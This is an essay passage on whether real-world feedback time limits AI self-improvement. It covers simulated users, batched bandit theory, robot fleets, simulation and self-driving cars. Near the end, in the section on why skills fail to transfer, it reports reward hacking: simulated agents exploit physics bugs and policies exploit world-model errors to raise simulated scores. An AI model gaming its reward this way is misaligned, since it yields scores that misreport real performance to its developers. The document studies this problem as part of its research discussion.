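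They doubt that recursive self-improvement would produce superintelligence, since better technical design wouldn't remove the external obstacles to building and using powerful systems. But they admit that their thesis is more likely to be wrong if recursive self-improvement happens. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) defends the framework "unless and until" there is such a discontinuity. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (November 2026) still expected human and organisational change to limit the pace of social transformation more than AI's capabilities do.

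### Can simulated people replace real ones?

Developers could avoid much of the waiting if a language model could simulate the user. For example, a simulated student could take thousands of lessons overnight, and no real student would have to sit through the bad ones. This would help only if the simulated student responded as real students do.

*Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) tested how well language models can imitate particular people. The researchers gave a model one person's answers to more than 500 questions about their background, personality, reasoning and economic choices, and asked it to answer new questions as that person would. They also asked the person the same new questions. The 19 studies covered 164 outcomes, such as whether someone would share a particular article or apply for a particular job.

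These "digital twins" scored 0.748 for accuracy, where 1 is a perfect match. Random answers scored 0.629. The same model scored 0.734 when given no information about the person and 0.746 when given only basic facts such as age, sex, income and politics, so hundreds of further answers from the person made almost no difference to accuracy. Those answers somewhat improved the model's predictions of who would give higher or lower answers than other people, but the correlation between twins and humans was still only about 0.20, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

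The twins weren't much better at predicting averages. The researchers calculated that the twins estimated the average human answer about as accurately as a survey of ten real people would. Creating thousands more twins wouldn't fix this, because they share the same biases. Peng and colleagues found, for example, that the twins relied on stereotypes and were more rational than the people they imitated.

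Answering a survey is easier than taking part in a conversation, where each reply affects the next. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people and 31 language models play the same airline and retail customers in 165 tasks. The same customer-service agent succeeded in 63.6 percent of tasks with people and in up to 77.8 percent with simulated customers.

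The simulated customers were too easy to deal with. They tended to volunteer all the relevant details at once, and they rarely got angry. When GPT-4o played the customer, 49 percent of its messages were polite, compared with 15.3 percent of people's. An agent that practised on them might learn little about handling someone who is vague or annoyed. The gap between simulated and real customers could be even wider, because the human participants were also acting and had no refund at stake.

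Automatic scoring didn't solve the problem either. The test included a program that checked whether the agent had left the company's database in the correct state. The result was available immediately, but it measured something different from what the customers cared about. People judged 70.6 percent of the conversations that failed this check to be successful, and 33 percent of those that passed to be unsuccessful or only partly successful.

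More capable models may not imitate people better. Zhou and colleagues found that, outside OpenAI's GPT series, models with greater general ability weren't reliably better at imitating users. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) describes research which found that training a language model to be an assistant makes it less like people. How well a model imitates people also depends on who they are. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated users with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, and found the worst match for speakers of African American Vernacular English and Indian English.

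Sutton thinks the whole approach is mistaken. In an interview with Sequoia Capital, he told the investors that he cared what they were thinking because they had discussed investing that day, and argued that "there's no way we can have synthetic data for other people's minds". His argument follows from his view that the world is far more complex than any simulation of it, partly because it contains so many other minds.

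Taken literally, Sutton's claim is too strong, since even a correlation of 0.20 is better than nothing. Zhou and colleagues still recommend simulated users for quick, broad comparisons between agents, as long as real people repeat a smaller set of the tasks. This could save a lot of time in finding obvious faults. Simulation works best for immediate reactions, because researchers can soon compare them with real ones. A simulated student might roughly predict whether real students will enjoy a lesson, but developers would still have to wait for next summer's exam to find out whether the lesson helps students pass it.

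## Can many agents learning at once shorten the wait?

A company that tries out its AI tutor on 100,000 students instead of 1,000 gets a hundred times as many exam results, but it still has to wait until next summer for them. More agents produce more results in a given time, but each result takes just as long to arrive. The extra results can remove nearly all of the wait in some kinds of learning and none of it in others.

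### Trials and rounds

A trial is one attempt with one outcome, such as a single grasp. A serial round can contain any number of trials, as long as the learner can plan them all before seeing any results. For example, the protein laboratory that GPT-5 directed tested about 36,000 recipes in six rounds.

If every trial takes equally long, the total wall-clock time is roughly:

T = max(M/K, R) × h + R × u

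If a learner needs M trials and K agents share them equally, each agent does M/K trials, one after another. The learner still has to wait for at least one result in each of R serial rounds. If feedback takes time h to arrive, the total wait is at least R × h, however many agents there are. Updating the learner after each round takes time u, which adds R × u if the agents stand idle during the updates.

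Suppose a robot needs a million grasps at ten seconds each. One robot takes ten million seconds, or about 116 days. A thousand robots take 10,000 seconds, or just under three hours, plus time for updates. If there are 20 rounds and each update takes an hour, the thousand robots finish in about 23 hours, 20 of which are spent on updates. Adding another thousand robots would save less than an hour and a half. Cursor also keeps its rounds short by pooling feedback from many users.

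Suppose a researcher needs five experiments, each takes a year to give a result, and each result determines what to test next. R is 5 and h is one year, so the work takes five years. Running a thousand experiments side by side each year would probably help the researcher make better decisions, but the work would still take five years.

Extra agents stop saving time once K reaches M/R, because each agent then does only one trial per round. In the grasping example, that limit is 50,000 robots, more than a real laboratory could afford. In the yearly experiments, the limit can be a single agent.

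The formula doesn't show that M and R affect each other. A learner that has to plan a huge batch of trials in advance will waste some of them on options that early results would have ruled out, so cutting the number of rounds usually raises the number of trials. Theorists have worked out how steep this trade-off is in some simplified settings.

### How many rounds does a learner need?

Doctors running a clinical trial can't usually wait for one patient's outcome before treating the next, so they treat patients in groups. In *Batched bandit problems*, Perchet, Rigollet and colleagues (2015) studied how much this grouping reduces the total benefit to patients when there are two treatments and nobody knows which is better. In a bandit problem, a learner repeatedly chooses between options with unknown payoffs, like a gambler choosing between slot machines, or "one-armed bandits". They assumed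 that each treatment has a fixed average effect, that patients' outcomes vary independently around it without too many extreme values, and that the researchers know the total number of patients in advance. They measured regret, the total benefit lost because some patients get the worse treatment.

Their method gives each treatment to half the patients in a batch and then checks whether one is clearly better. If one is, all later patients get it. Otherwise, the next batch is split again. In the final batch, everyone gets whichever treatment has the better average so far. The batches grow quickly. With a million patients and three batches, the checks come after a few thousand patients and again after roughly a hundred thousand.

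Perchet and colleagues proved that with M patients and R batches, the lowest achievable worst-case regret grows as M^(1/(2 − 2^(1−R))), ignoring logarithmic factors. The last column below leaves out constants and logarithms, so its values are useful only for comparing rows.

| Batches | Worst-case regret grows as | With a million patients |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | M | 1,000,000 |
| 2 | M^(2/3) | 10,000 |
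| 3 | M^(4/7) | about 2,700 |
| 4 | M^(8/15) | about 1,600 |
| 5 | M^(16/31) | about 1,250 |
| One per patient | M^(1/2) | 1,000 |

The number of batches needed to match the bottom row grows roughly as the base-2 logarithm of the natural logarithm of M. That double logarithm is less than four for a million patients and less than five for a trillion.

The number of batches can make a big difference to how long a study takes. Perchet and colleagues considered a study that tested people for sexually transmitted infections six months after an intervention. Their method would take a year and a half, while UCB2, a standard method that updates much more often, could need 56 batches, or 28 years. Updating less often has a drawback, since UCB2 usually had lower regret in their simulations. But in one set of simulations, with 10,000 to 40,000 patients, their method did better with five batches than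 UCB2 did with about fifty.

In *Batched Multi-armed Bandits Problem* (2019), Gao, Han and colleagues extended the result to any number of options, assuming normally distributed outcomes. They proved that a number of rounds on the order of log log M is both sufficient and necessary for the best worst-case regret, within logarithmic factors. Letting the learner choose the size of each batch as it goes barely helps. When the best option beats the others by a clear margin, a learner that updates after every trial can get its regret down to the order of log M, far below the square root of M. Matching that in batches takes more rounds. A number on the order of log M is enough (the natural logarithm of a million is about 14), and a number on the order of log M divided by log log M is necessary. *Regret Bounds for Batched Bandits* (2019) shows that order log M rounds also bring the regret within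 a constant factor of what constant updating achieves.

A learner choosing from a fixed list of options can do almost as well with a few huge rounds of trials as with a million tiny ones. For example, a company that wants to know which of 20 lesson plans leads to the best exam results needs many students but only a few summers of exams.

These theorems apply only if the list is complete before the first round, and in research it often isn't. The most useful outcome of an experiment may be that it suggests a compound or a lesson plan that nobody had thought of.

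### Tasks that hide their later steps

Even a learner that knows every available action may be unable to try the later steps of a task until it has mastered the earlier ones. *Towards Deployment-Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a medical treatment with several stages. If the first stage doesn't work, patients may refuse to continue, and the doctors learn little about the second.

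Huang and colleagues worked out how many deployments such tasks require. In each deployment, the learner collects a large batch of experience with a fixed policy (its rule for choosing actions) and updates the policy only afterward, so a deployment is a serial round.

They studied "linear" tasks with H steps, in which the reward and the chance of each next situation are linear functions of d known features of the current situation and action. The learner doesn't know the coefficients. It has to find, with a chosen probability, a policy within a chosen margin of the best one. Each round can contain many attempts, but their number, N, has to be set in advance and can grow only polynomially with d, H and the required precision. Without the limit on N's growth, the learner could try exponentially many policies at once and finish in a single round.

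Huang and colleagues proved two lower bounds, which hold for any learning method when d is at least 4:

- If each round uses one deterministic policy, which always does the same thing in the same circumstances, some tasks need on the order of d × H rounds.
- If a round can mix many policies, some tasks still need on the order of H divided by log_d(NH), which is H apart from logarithmic factors.

They also designed methods that nearly reach both limits, although the mixed-policy method needs bigger batches when parts of the task are hard to reach. So for the hardest tasks of this kind, the number of rounds grows with the length of the task, and a large fleet of agents reduces it only by a logarithmic factor.

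A combination lock with 60 dials illustrates that logarithm. Each dial has ten positions, and after each try the lock shows how many dials are right before the first mistake. One robot working through the dials in order might need up to 600 tries. Ten robots can test every position of the next dial at once, so they need 60 rounds. A thousand robots can test every setting of the next three dials at once and finish in 20 rounds, and a million can test the next six and finish in ten. Going from one robot to ten cuts the wait tenfold, but going from a thousand to a million only halves it, while the total number of tries rises from 20,000 to ten million. Opening the lock in one round would take 10^60 robots.

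The bounds describe the worst case, in which a learner starts with no idea what the later steps look like. Real tasks are rarely this hard. Huang and colleagues point out that fewer rounds might be enough if the learner's starting situations already covered most of the task. A robot that has watched people do the whole job is in roughly this position.

### Does insight come one step at a time?

*The Novelty Bottleneck* (Liang, 2026) makes a broader argument against parallel agents, based on how discoveries depend on each other. It uses Amdahl's law, a rule from computing. If 10 percent of a job has to happen in sequence, even unlimited helpers can make the job at most ten times faster, because that 10 percent takes as long as before. Liang suggests that perhaps 90 percent of scientific work is routine and 10 percent is a chain of insights, each of which depends on understanding the last.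 That would limit the speedup to tenfold, in line with Amodei's forecast for biology. Liang applies this reasoning to AI that improves AI as well. New architectures and training methods need new ideas, so "adding more agent instances doesn't help."

The mathematics in the paper doesn't support this conclusion. Liang models the human effort of instructing AI agents and checking and correcting their work. In the model, a task is a long list of decisions, some of them new to the agent, and human effort grows in proportion to the length of the list. But Liang assumes that the decisions are roughly independent, so different people can make them at the same time. When Liang extends the model to teams, the members divide this work, and a big enough team finishes in a time that grows only with the square root of the task's size. Liang's claim that insight is serial comes later and is an assertion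 about how discovery works.

Some discoveries do have to come in order. Nobody could have designed a drug to block a protein before someone had found the protein. But even if every insight depends on the one before, many agents can look for the next one at once. Suppose an agent has a 1 percent chance of finding it in any given month. One agent will take 100 months on average, while a thousand working independently will almost certainly find it in the first month. A chain of ten such insights would then take about ten months instead of more than 80 years. But the agents have to try different things. A thousand copies of one model may all have the same idea, and then they would be little faster than a single agent.

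Liang also accepts that AI could finish a serial chain sooner by thinking faster. An AI that thinks 100 times as fast as a researcher could do a year of serial thinking in a few days. Most of the remaining time would then be spent waiting for experiments, which Liang's model deliberately leaves out.

The framework also assumes that an agent doesn't learn during a task. Liang says this assumption is where the framework is most likely to fail, because an agent that learned as it went would need less and less help from people. Silver and Sutton want to build that kind of agent. Liang replies that no current system learns during a task well enough to change the result.

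### Robot fleets

Google tested the simplest version of parallel learning in *Learning Hand-Eye Coordination for Robotic Grasping with Deep Learning* (Levine, Pastor and colleagues, 2016), which had between 6 and 14 robot arms pick objects out of bins for two months. The arms made more than 800,000 attempts, which trained a single neural network to predict whether a given movement would end in a successful grasp. One arm would have needed between one year and a little over two to make as many attempts. If the arms had run day and night, each attempt would have taken about 40 to 90 seconds, including any downtime, so the ten seconds in the earlier example is optimistic. The researchers updated the network only four times while collecting the data, and a task that needs so many trials but so few rounds of updates is the best case for a fleet.

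Two years later, *QT-Opt* (Kalashnikov, Irpan and colleagues, 2018) used reinforcement learning on seven robot arms. Over several weeks, the arms made 580,000 attempts to pick up about 1,000 different objects. Each arm checked its own success by dropping the object and comparing camera images, so nobody had to score the attempts. The system eventually picked up 96 percent of objects it had never seen before.

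The same project also showed that fresh experience can be more useful than a larger amount of old experience. According to *How to Train Your Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning; Lessons We've Learned* (2021), the system succeeded on 86 percent of grasps when it learned only from stored attempts. Another 28,000 grasps, collected while it was training, raised that to 96 percent while adding only about 5 percent more data. The new grasps came from a more skilled system, so they contained the mistakes it was still making. Adding the same number of older grasps would probably have helped much less.

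Current robots do harder jobs. _π*0.6_ (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company Physical Intelligence trained robots to fold laundry, assemble boxes and make espresso. The model first learned from tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations on many kinds of robot. One person working full time would need at least ten years to record 20,000 hours, but a hundred people could do it in about five weeks, because no demonstration has to wait for another. The model then improved through practice, using a method called RECAP. The robots attempt a task, and people record whether they succeed and sometimes take over to correct a mistake. A second network estimates how close the robot is to finishing the task at each moment, and RECAP uses these estimates to label each action good or bad, depending on whether it helped enough. The model trains on all the actions with their labels,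 then goes back to work with the "good" label as an instruction, and the next round begins.

After two rounds of practice, robots folded 50 percent more T-shirts and shorts per hour. In each round, four robots made a total of 300 attempts without human corrections. This would have taken a little over four hours if every attempt had run to the 200-second limit, not counting the time to reset the table. Each round of box assembly used 600 attempts without corrections and 360 with them, or up to 160 hours of robot time. Output fell after the first round, but after the second it was double the starting level. Practice also more than doubled output and roughly halved the failure rate on espresso and a wider range of laundry, and one robot made espresso for 13 hours straight.

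At this scale, real-world time is barely an obstacle. A few hours or days of practice turned a mediocre box-folding robot into one that a factory could use. The bigger obstacle is human labour. People still had to judge the attempts, step in and reset the scene, so a fleet of a thousand robots might need hundreds of people to look after it. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of the field, recommends that researchers report how often people had to intervene. Each round also takes longer than the practice itself. The survey describes the same cycle of collecting a batch of data, updating the model and testing the new version on the robot before relying on it.

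### When more robot practice stops helping

The formula treats every trial as equally useful, which is often wrong. Mirchandani, Belkhale and colleagues (2024), in *So You Think You Can Scale Up Autonomous Robot Data Collection?*, tested a popular method in which a robot learns from human demonstrations, practises by itself, and then trains again on its own successes. They collected more than 100 hours of practice and ran more than 10,000 tests on real robots, plus further tests in simulation.

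Practice typically raised success rates by around 10 percent, and then the gains levelled off. Further rounds of practice didn't reliably help either, and on one simulated task performance got worse. A small number of extra human demonstrations beat even ten times as much data from the robot's own practice. The method also kept only successful attempts, so a robot that could put a nut on a peg 47 percent of the time had to make over 200 attempts to collect 100 successes.

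One likely reason for the plateau is that a robot succeeds mostly in situations it can already handle. Luo and colleagues similarly say in their survey that experience helps only if it addresses what the learner still lacks, and that a robot can easily collect more of the grasps it already makes well. A thousand robots running the same model would collect a thousand times as many of those grasps.

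Mirchandani and colleagues had trouble even getting robots to practise alone. They planned to study laundry but found it too hard to reset, so they tried folding a sock. The network they trained to recognise a properly folded sock was wrong 10 to 20 percent of the time. They switched to hanging an oven mitt on a hook, but the mitt seemed to lose its shape over hundreds of attempts. The success rate fell during the day and recovered after the mitt had been left unused. The mitt also got stuck or fell out of reach about once in a hundred attempts, so they tied a string to it. They eventually used a roll of tape and a plastic nut for their main real-world comparisons.

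RECAP's results a year later look much better, but the two studies aren't directly comparable. Mirchandani and colleagues trained a new model from scratch for each task, whereas Physical Intelligence started with a model already trained on a huge, varied set of demonstrations. RECAP also had people judge every attempt and, on some tasks, correct mistakes. Much of its gain on T-shirts and shorts came from speed, which the earlier study didn't measure. The plateau is therefore good evidence about one training method, but only weak evidence about robot practice in general. It still suggests the fleet arithmetic is too optimistic, because a developer can't assume that the next 100,000 trials will teach a robot as much as the last 100,000 did. Developers might get further by having robots practise in simulation or by finding algorithms that learn more from each trial.

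### Copying a skill

Once one robot has a skill, others can have it almost immediately. The QT-Opt network, which seven robots trained through several weeks of practice, had about 1.2 million weights. At four bytes each, they fit in a file of about five megabytes, which a new robot of the same design can load in seconds.

People can't copy a skill from one brain to another. An experienced surgeon can write a textbook, give lectures and guide a trainee's hands, but the trainee still needs years of practice. Much of the surgeon's skill lies in the connections between brain cells. Nobody can read out those connections, and they wouldn't fit another brain anyway, because its cells are connected differently. If it takes five years of practice to train one surgeon, training 10,000 takes 50,000 years of practice. If a robot surgeon took five years to train, its skill could be transferred to the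 next 9,999 in the time it takes to copy a file.

Robots can share experience while they learn. Google's robot arms all contributed to one network, so each benefited from the others' mistakes. Two surgeons who have practised separately can tell each other what they have learned, but they can't merge their skills. Separately trained neural networks are also difficult to merge, because the meaning of each weight depends on all the others. Developers can instead pool the robots' recordings and train one network on all of them.

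Copying works less well when the robots or their surroundings differ. The arms in Levine and colleagues' experiment had different camera positions, and their grippers wore down unevenly. One network could still control them all because it used camera images to keep correcting the gripper's movement. A robot with a different kind of hand would probably need more practice. Copying can also spread a bad habit from one robot to all the others at the next update.

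Copying gives AI much less of an advantage with facts, because people can share those too. When a trial shows that a drug works, every doctor can read the result and prescribe the drug without repeating the trial.

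## Can simulation replace the physical world?

Robot fleets wear out and need people to look after them, and a grasp takes several seconds however many robots there are. A simulator is a program that calculates what would happen after each action, so it can return a cup to the table instantly, and nothing breaks. But skills learned in a simulator often work less well on a physical robot, a loss of performance that researchers call the sim-to-real gap.

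### Centuries of practice in a few days

A physics simulator tracks the position and speed of every object in a scene. It calculates the forces, moves everything forward by a tiny fraction of a second, and repeats. If a computer can calculate ten simulated seconds in one real second, an agent gets experience ten times faster than it would in the physical world. Developers usually gain even more by running many copies at once. The hypothetical robot arm from earlier needed almost twelve days for 100,000 tries. With 4,000 simulated arms, each moving at normal speed, the same number would take about four minutes.

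OpenAI Five learned the video game Dota 2 by playing against copies of itself. It played the equivalent of about 45,000 years in ten months and beat the world champions in April 2019. It had no sim-to-real gap because it trained in the same game it competed in. Chess has no such gap either, and writing code largely doesn't.

A robot hand is harder, because nobody can measure the friction of every fingertip exactly. In *Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation* (2018), OpenAI trained a simulated hand to turn a block to requested orientations, giving it about 100 years of practice in 50 hours. The researchers used domain randomisation, varying the simulator's physics between attempts, including the friction, the block's size and weight, and the strength of the motors. A policy that works at only one level of friction fails in most of these simulated worlds, so training favours policies that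 work across the whole range. If the real hand falls within that range, the policy has a good chance of working there too. The network also had a memory, which let it adjust to how the block was responding.

In simulation, the hand typically turned the block 50 times in a row, the most the test allowed. The real hand typically managed 13 turns before it dropped the block or got stuck. A policy trained without randomisation typically managed none on the real hand, although it took only about an hour and a half to train. Randomisation required over 30 times as much practice, but this was worthwhile because the extra practice took two days of computer time and no robot time. OpenAI's later hand, which manipulated a Rubik's cube, had about 13,000 simulated years of practice and solved a fully scrambled cube in two out of ten attempts.

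### Walking in minutes

Simulators have since become much faster. Nikita Rudin and colleagues, in *Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), simulated thousands of four-legged robots on a single graphics chip. The robots learned to walk on flat ground in under four minutes and on rough ground in about twenty. A real robot then climbed stairs using the same policy, with no further training. The robot was less reliable than in simulation because its map of the ground ahead contained errors, so the researchers lowered its top speed.

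When training takes twenty minutes, much of the remaining delay comes from engineers writing a reward, looking at the result and trying again. Eureka (2023) gave this job to GPT-4. GPT-4 wrote several versions of the reward code, a simulator trained a policy with each, and GPT-4 used the results to write better versions. Its rewards beat those written by human experts on 83 percent of 29 tasks, but Luo and colleagues point out in their survey that all of this happened in simulation.

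DrEureka (2024) extended the method to real robots. After training a first policy, it changed the simulator's physics one setting at a time to find how far each could change before the policy failed. GPT-4 then used these limits to choose how much to randomise each setting. On a real four-legged robot, the best resulting policy walked 34 percent faster and 20 percent further than one that human engineers had designed. Both figures compare real-world performance, so they don't measure how much performance either policy lost when it left the simulator. DrEureka also taught a robot to walk on top of a yoga ball, even though the simulator couldn't model the ball's bouncy surface properly.

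These results weaken the brake claim more than the robot hand does. The coding agents in ENPIRE, described earlier, had to test their changes on a real robot. An agent that can test its changes in a fast simulator gets results in minutes, so it can try many more ways of teaching a robot before anyone uses a real one. Someone still has to test whether the changes it chooses also help on real hardware, and those tests run at the robot's own speed.

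### Simulators that learn

Engineers write most physics simulators by hand, which works well for rigid legs on hard ground and less well for towels, soup or soft fruit. A world model instead learns from recordings of what happened after each action. An agent can then practise inside the model, which responds to each of the agent's actions by generating the next moments of video or a more compact description of the scene.

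Dreamer 4, which Danijar Hafner and colleagues at Google DeepMind described in 2025, learned a world model of the video game Minecraft from about 2,500 hours of recorded human play. An agent then practised entirely inside the model. When the researchers let it play the real game, it found diamonds, which takes a long chain of steps, in 0.7 percent of hour-long attempts. That rate is low, but striking for an agent that had never played the game. The method still needed real-world time, because people had to play the recorded hours, and this test was in a game rather than on a robot.

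Google DeepMind's Genie models generate worlds that a person or an agent can explore. Genie 3, released in August 2025, generated them in real time from a written description, but they stayed consistent for only a few minutes, and Google DeepMind listed interaction between several independent agents as an unsolved problem. In October 2026, *Genie 4* (Hadsell, Rivas and Qi, 2026) announced a successor with sound, more advanced physics and more natural human movement. These improvements should make the worlds more useful for training, but convincing video isn't enough for a robot, because a generated hand can appear to grip a cup firmly when the same grip would let a real one fall.

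In *PlayWorld*, Yin, Mei and colleagues (2026) tested a learned world model on this kind of problem. They suspected that such models get physical contact wrong because developers train them on demonstrations, in which people nearly always succeed. A model trained on few failed grasps tends to predict success whatever the robot does. So they let a robot play unattended for up to eight hours at a stretch, during which it missed, bumped and dropped things. One AI model generated tasks based on what was on the table, such as putting a carrot in a bowl or dragging a towel, and another controlled the robot as it attempted them. If an object drifted towards the edge of the robot's reach, the first model generated an instruction to bring it back.

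The researchers trained a video model on 30 hours of this play and used it in two ways. The first was to predict how well robots would perform. They ran 18 policies of varying quality, each 20 times on a real robot and 50 times in the model. The correlation between the predicted and real success rates was 0.88, which means that the policy with the higher predicted rate was usually the better one. The predicted rates themselves could still be wrong, since a model whose predictions were always 20 points too high could have a correlation of 1.

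They also used reinforcement learning inside the model to improve policies trained on no more than ten demonstrations. On two tasks, taking a carrot out of a bowl and folding a towel, this raised success on the real robot by up to 65 percent. The robot also learned to recover from mistakes that the demonstrations didn't cover. Each success rate came from only 20 real attempts, so the size of the gain is uncertain, and two tabletop tasks are a narrow test. Still, this is good evidence that a robot can learn useful skills in a simulator built from its own experience.

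### Why some skills don't survive

Contact between objects causes much of the trouble in simulation. While an arm moves through the air, a small error in the simulator puts the gripper a millimetre out of place. When the gripper closes on a cup, that millimetre can determine whether the cup stays upright or falls over, which affects everything that follows. Yin and colleagues describe video models in which objects duplicate when a robot grasps them or vanish when touched. They note that the same kind of model can already produce long, realistic driving scenes, which involve little contact between objects.

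Errors also build up over time. If a world model predicts each step correctly 99.9 percent of the time, it will almost always get through ten steps without a mistake, but it has only about a 37 percent chance of getting through 1,000. Long tasks therefore need either much better models or regular checks against the real world.

A simulator that is accurate when built can also become inaccurate within a few months as the robot wears. Randomisation helps because a policy that can handle a wide range of friction can also handle friction that changes. But it helps only with changes that someone thought to randomise, and a policy trained for a wide range of conditions may be slower or clumsier than one fitted to the exact robot.

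More practice can make these problems worse, because a policy can earn reward by exploiting errors in the simulator, which is another form of reward hacking. In OpenAI's hide-and-seek experiments in 2019, simulated agents learned to stand on a box and ride it to their opponents' shelter, because the simulator let them move themselves without touching the ground. Yin and colleagues found the same problem when they trained policies in a learned model built only from demonstrations. The policies exploited cases where the model wrongly predicted success, and did worse on the real robot. Even with the better model, long training eventually reduced real success while the simulated score kept rising.

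Some policies exploited errors in the model by learning nonsensical tricks but still worked on the robot, possibly because the situations that set off the tricks never came up in reality. Nobody can tell from the simulated score alone whether a policy's tricks will do harm. Yin and colleagues recommend using results on the real robot to decide when to stop training. An agent might get a year of simulated practice overnight, but its developers would then need a day of real attempts to find out whether it had improved.

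The most important physical product for AI that improves itself is probably the computer chip, and chips are well suited to simulation because engineers design them to behave predictably. Design teams run huge numbers of simulated tests before sending a design to a factory. Even so, in a 2024 industry survey by Siemens and the Wilson Research Group, only 14 percent of chip projects got a working design on the first attempt. Many of the faults were mistakes in the chip's logic that the right simulated test could have revealed. Better AI could catch more of these mistakes without any new physical experience, and each catch would save months of waiting for new samples.

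### What driving taught that simulation hadn't

Self-driving cars are the best test of simulation so far, because companies have spent years and billions of dollars on it and have since put the resulting cars on public roads. By 2020, Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet, had driven about 20 million miles on public roads and 15 billion in simulation, or 750 simulated miles for each real one. By February 2026, it had driven nearly 200 million miles with nobody at the wheel and billions more in simulation.

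Simulation is valuable for self-driving cars because dangerous events are rare. A car might drive for years before a child runs out from behind a particular kind of van, but engineers can simulate that moment thousands of times in a night, varying the child's speed, the weather and the position of the van. Waymo has also built a world model on top of Genie 3 that generates scenes its cars have rarely or never encountered, such as a tornado or an elephant in the road. The model learned how elephants move from videos, which may be good enough to teach a car to stop.

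But real driving still revealed faults. In autumn 2025, the school district in Austin, Texas, reported 19 cases of Waymo cars illegally passing school buses that had stopped to let children on or off. Waymo updated its software, but the district reported at least five more cases after the update. In December, the company issued a recall to change the software again. Stopped school buses are common and can be simulated without tools for generating rare events like tornadoes, yet the fault remained after billions of simulated miles.

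Later that month, a power cut put out traffic lights across a large part of San Francisco. Waymo's cars were designed to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, and they got through more than 7,000 of them that day. But they sometimes sent requests to remote staff to confirm that it was safe to go. So many requests arrived at once that the answers came late, and some cars sat blocking junctions. Even a perfectly accurate simulation of one car at one dark junction wouldn't have revealed the problem, because it came from hundreds of cars sharing a small number of remote staff.

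Both faults were easy to simulate once people knew about them. Real driving was needed mainly to find out what to simulate. After that, the simulator could turn one incident into thousands of practice cases. This saves a lot of real driving, but how long it takes to encounter something unexpected still depends on how much the cars drive.

The other people on the road are hard to simulate too. Human drivers may cut in front of a cautious robot car more often, and recordings made before robot cars arrived can't show this. Simulated drivers can be too well behaved, like the simulated customers described earlier.

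Proving that self-driving cars are safe also takes real miles. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated that the cars would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95 percent confidence, that they kill no more people per mile than human drivers do. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years. Ten thousand cars would need about six weeks, but a company would first need to be confident enough in them to put that many on the road. A major software update could also make some of the old evidence irrelevant.

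### The big world hypothesis

Sutton and his former student Khurram Javed think the gap between simulators and reality will never close. Sutton's point about simulated people was that the world is far too complex to simulate fully. In their "big world hypothesis", he and Javed add that the world is also vastly more complex than any agent in it, so an agent can never have a perfect model of it. In Sequoia Capital's interview, Sutton argues that an agent has to use a rough model that fits the part of the world it is currently in, and correct that model as it moves around. He concludes that the agent has to keep learning after training ends.

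Javed's objection to simulators is more practical. When one of the interviewers, the investor Sonya Huang, suggests that the newest self-driving companies have done very well by training mainly in simulation, Javed asks how many engineers it took to build those simulators. He expects that the companies trained a car in simulation, found the sim-to-real gap too big, fixed the simulator by hand, and repeated this several times. A company can afford this for cars, but nobody will hire a large team for every task people might want a machine to do. For example, to train a drone to navigate by echoes, as bats do, somebody would first have to understand echoes well enough to simulate them.

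The hypothesis is almost certainly true, but simulators can still be useful. A simulator for training a walking robot has to model only the few things that affect walking, and with randomisation it doesn't have to model even those exactly. It can leave out the stock market and people's minds. The hypothesis does imply that no single simulator will work for every task, which is a serious problem for a general agent but a minor one for a warehouse robot.

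Javed's point about engineers is a good one, but AI may weaken it. Coding agents can already write reward functions and rebuild a robot's training software, and they could probably repair many simulators too. A company might fix thousands of simulators without hiring thousands of engineers. The agents would still need to learn from the real world where each one was wrong.

Sutton and Javed want agents to use simulators. Javed says that "there is obviously value in learning from simulation", and that agents should learn from simulators they make themselves. An agent would learn a model of the world from its own experience, practise or plan with that model, and correct it whenever a prediction was wrong. With a simulator made by engineers, a person has to notice an error before it can be corrected.

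Sutton goes further and says that nobody in the field has yet learned a model and then planned with it. That isn't literally true, because MuZero, which Silver's team at DeepMind introduced in 2019, learned a model of chess, Go and dozens of Atari games and planned its moves with it. Javed immediately adds the narrower claim that no system has done this with concepts it discovered for itself. MuZero looked ahead one move at a time, whereas people planning a trip to another city think in large steps, such as getting to the airport, rather than in individual muscle movements.

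### How much real experience is enough?

Sutton's proposal weakens the limit that he and Silver describe. An agent that can do most of its practice inside a model it has built needs less physical experience for each skill. It still needs some to find out when the model is wrong.

PlayWorld used 30 hours of robot play to train a video model of a few objects on a table. At eight hours a night, that much play takes four nights, and the training took two days on eight high-end graphics chips, so the total was less than a week. But Yin and colleagues started with a video model already trained on DROID, about 350 hours of robot demonstrations that 50 people recorded over a year. The model that controlled the robot during play had also learned from a great deal of earlier data. Developers can reuse all of this for the next task, so each new skill needs much less new real-world experience than the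 total it depends on.

The kind of experience also seems to matter more than the amount. With six hours of data each, the model trained on robot play predicted missed grasps, slides, slips and collisions more accurately than the one trained on human demonstrations. Increasing the play data from six hours to 30 improved these predictions much less, and made those of collisions very slightly worse. Yin and colleagues say that their robot wasted time repeating similar movements, and that a robot could learn more per hour by looking for situations where its model's predictions were uncertain. They considered this but expected it to be unstable, because the model would have to change constantly while the robot was using it to decide what to try.

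For slower questions, a simulator that the agent builds itself might save a great deal of time and still leave a long wait. Suppose a skill takes 100 rounds to learn, one after another, and a good world model lets the agent do 95 of them in simulation. If a real round takes five hours, the wait falls from about three weeks to 25 hours. If a real round takes a year, as it could when studying a slow disease, the wait falls from a century to five years.

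The example also optimistically assumes that the agent has a good model of the disease. PlayWorld's robot could correct its model of a towel within seconds of pulling on one. An agent that predicts a patient's health ten years from now can check parts of the prediction early, using blood tests and scans, but it can't confirm the whole prediction until the ten years have passed. Simulation works best where real-world feedback is quick and inexpensive, so it is hardest to build in the fields where it would save the most time.

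### Where will Ineffable's agents learn?

Kahn (2026) reported in *Ineffable Intelligence adds 6 "cofounders," hiring from Google DeepMind and InstaDeep* that Silver's company raised $1.1 billion in April at a $5 billion valuation and is committed to reaching superintelligence through reinforcement learning. Three of the company's new cofounders worked with Silver on AlphaStar, which mastered the video game StarCraft II.

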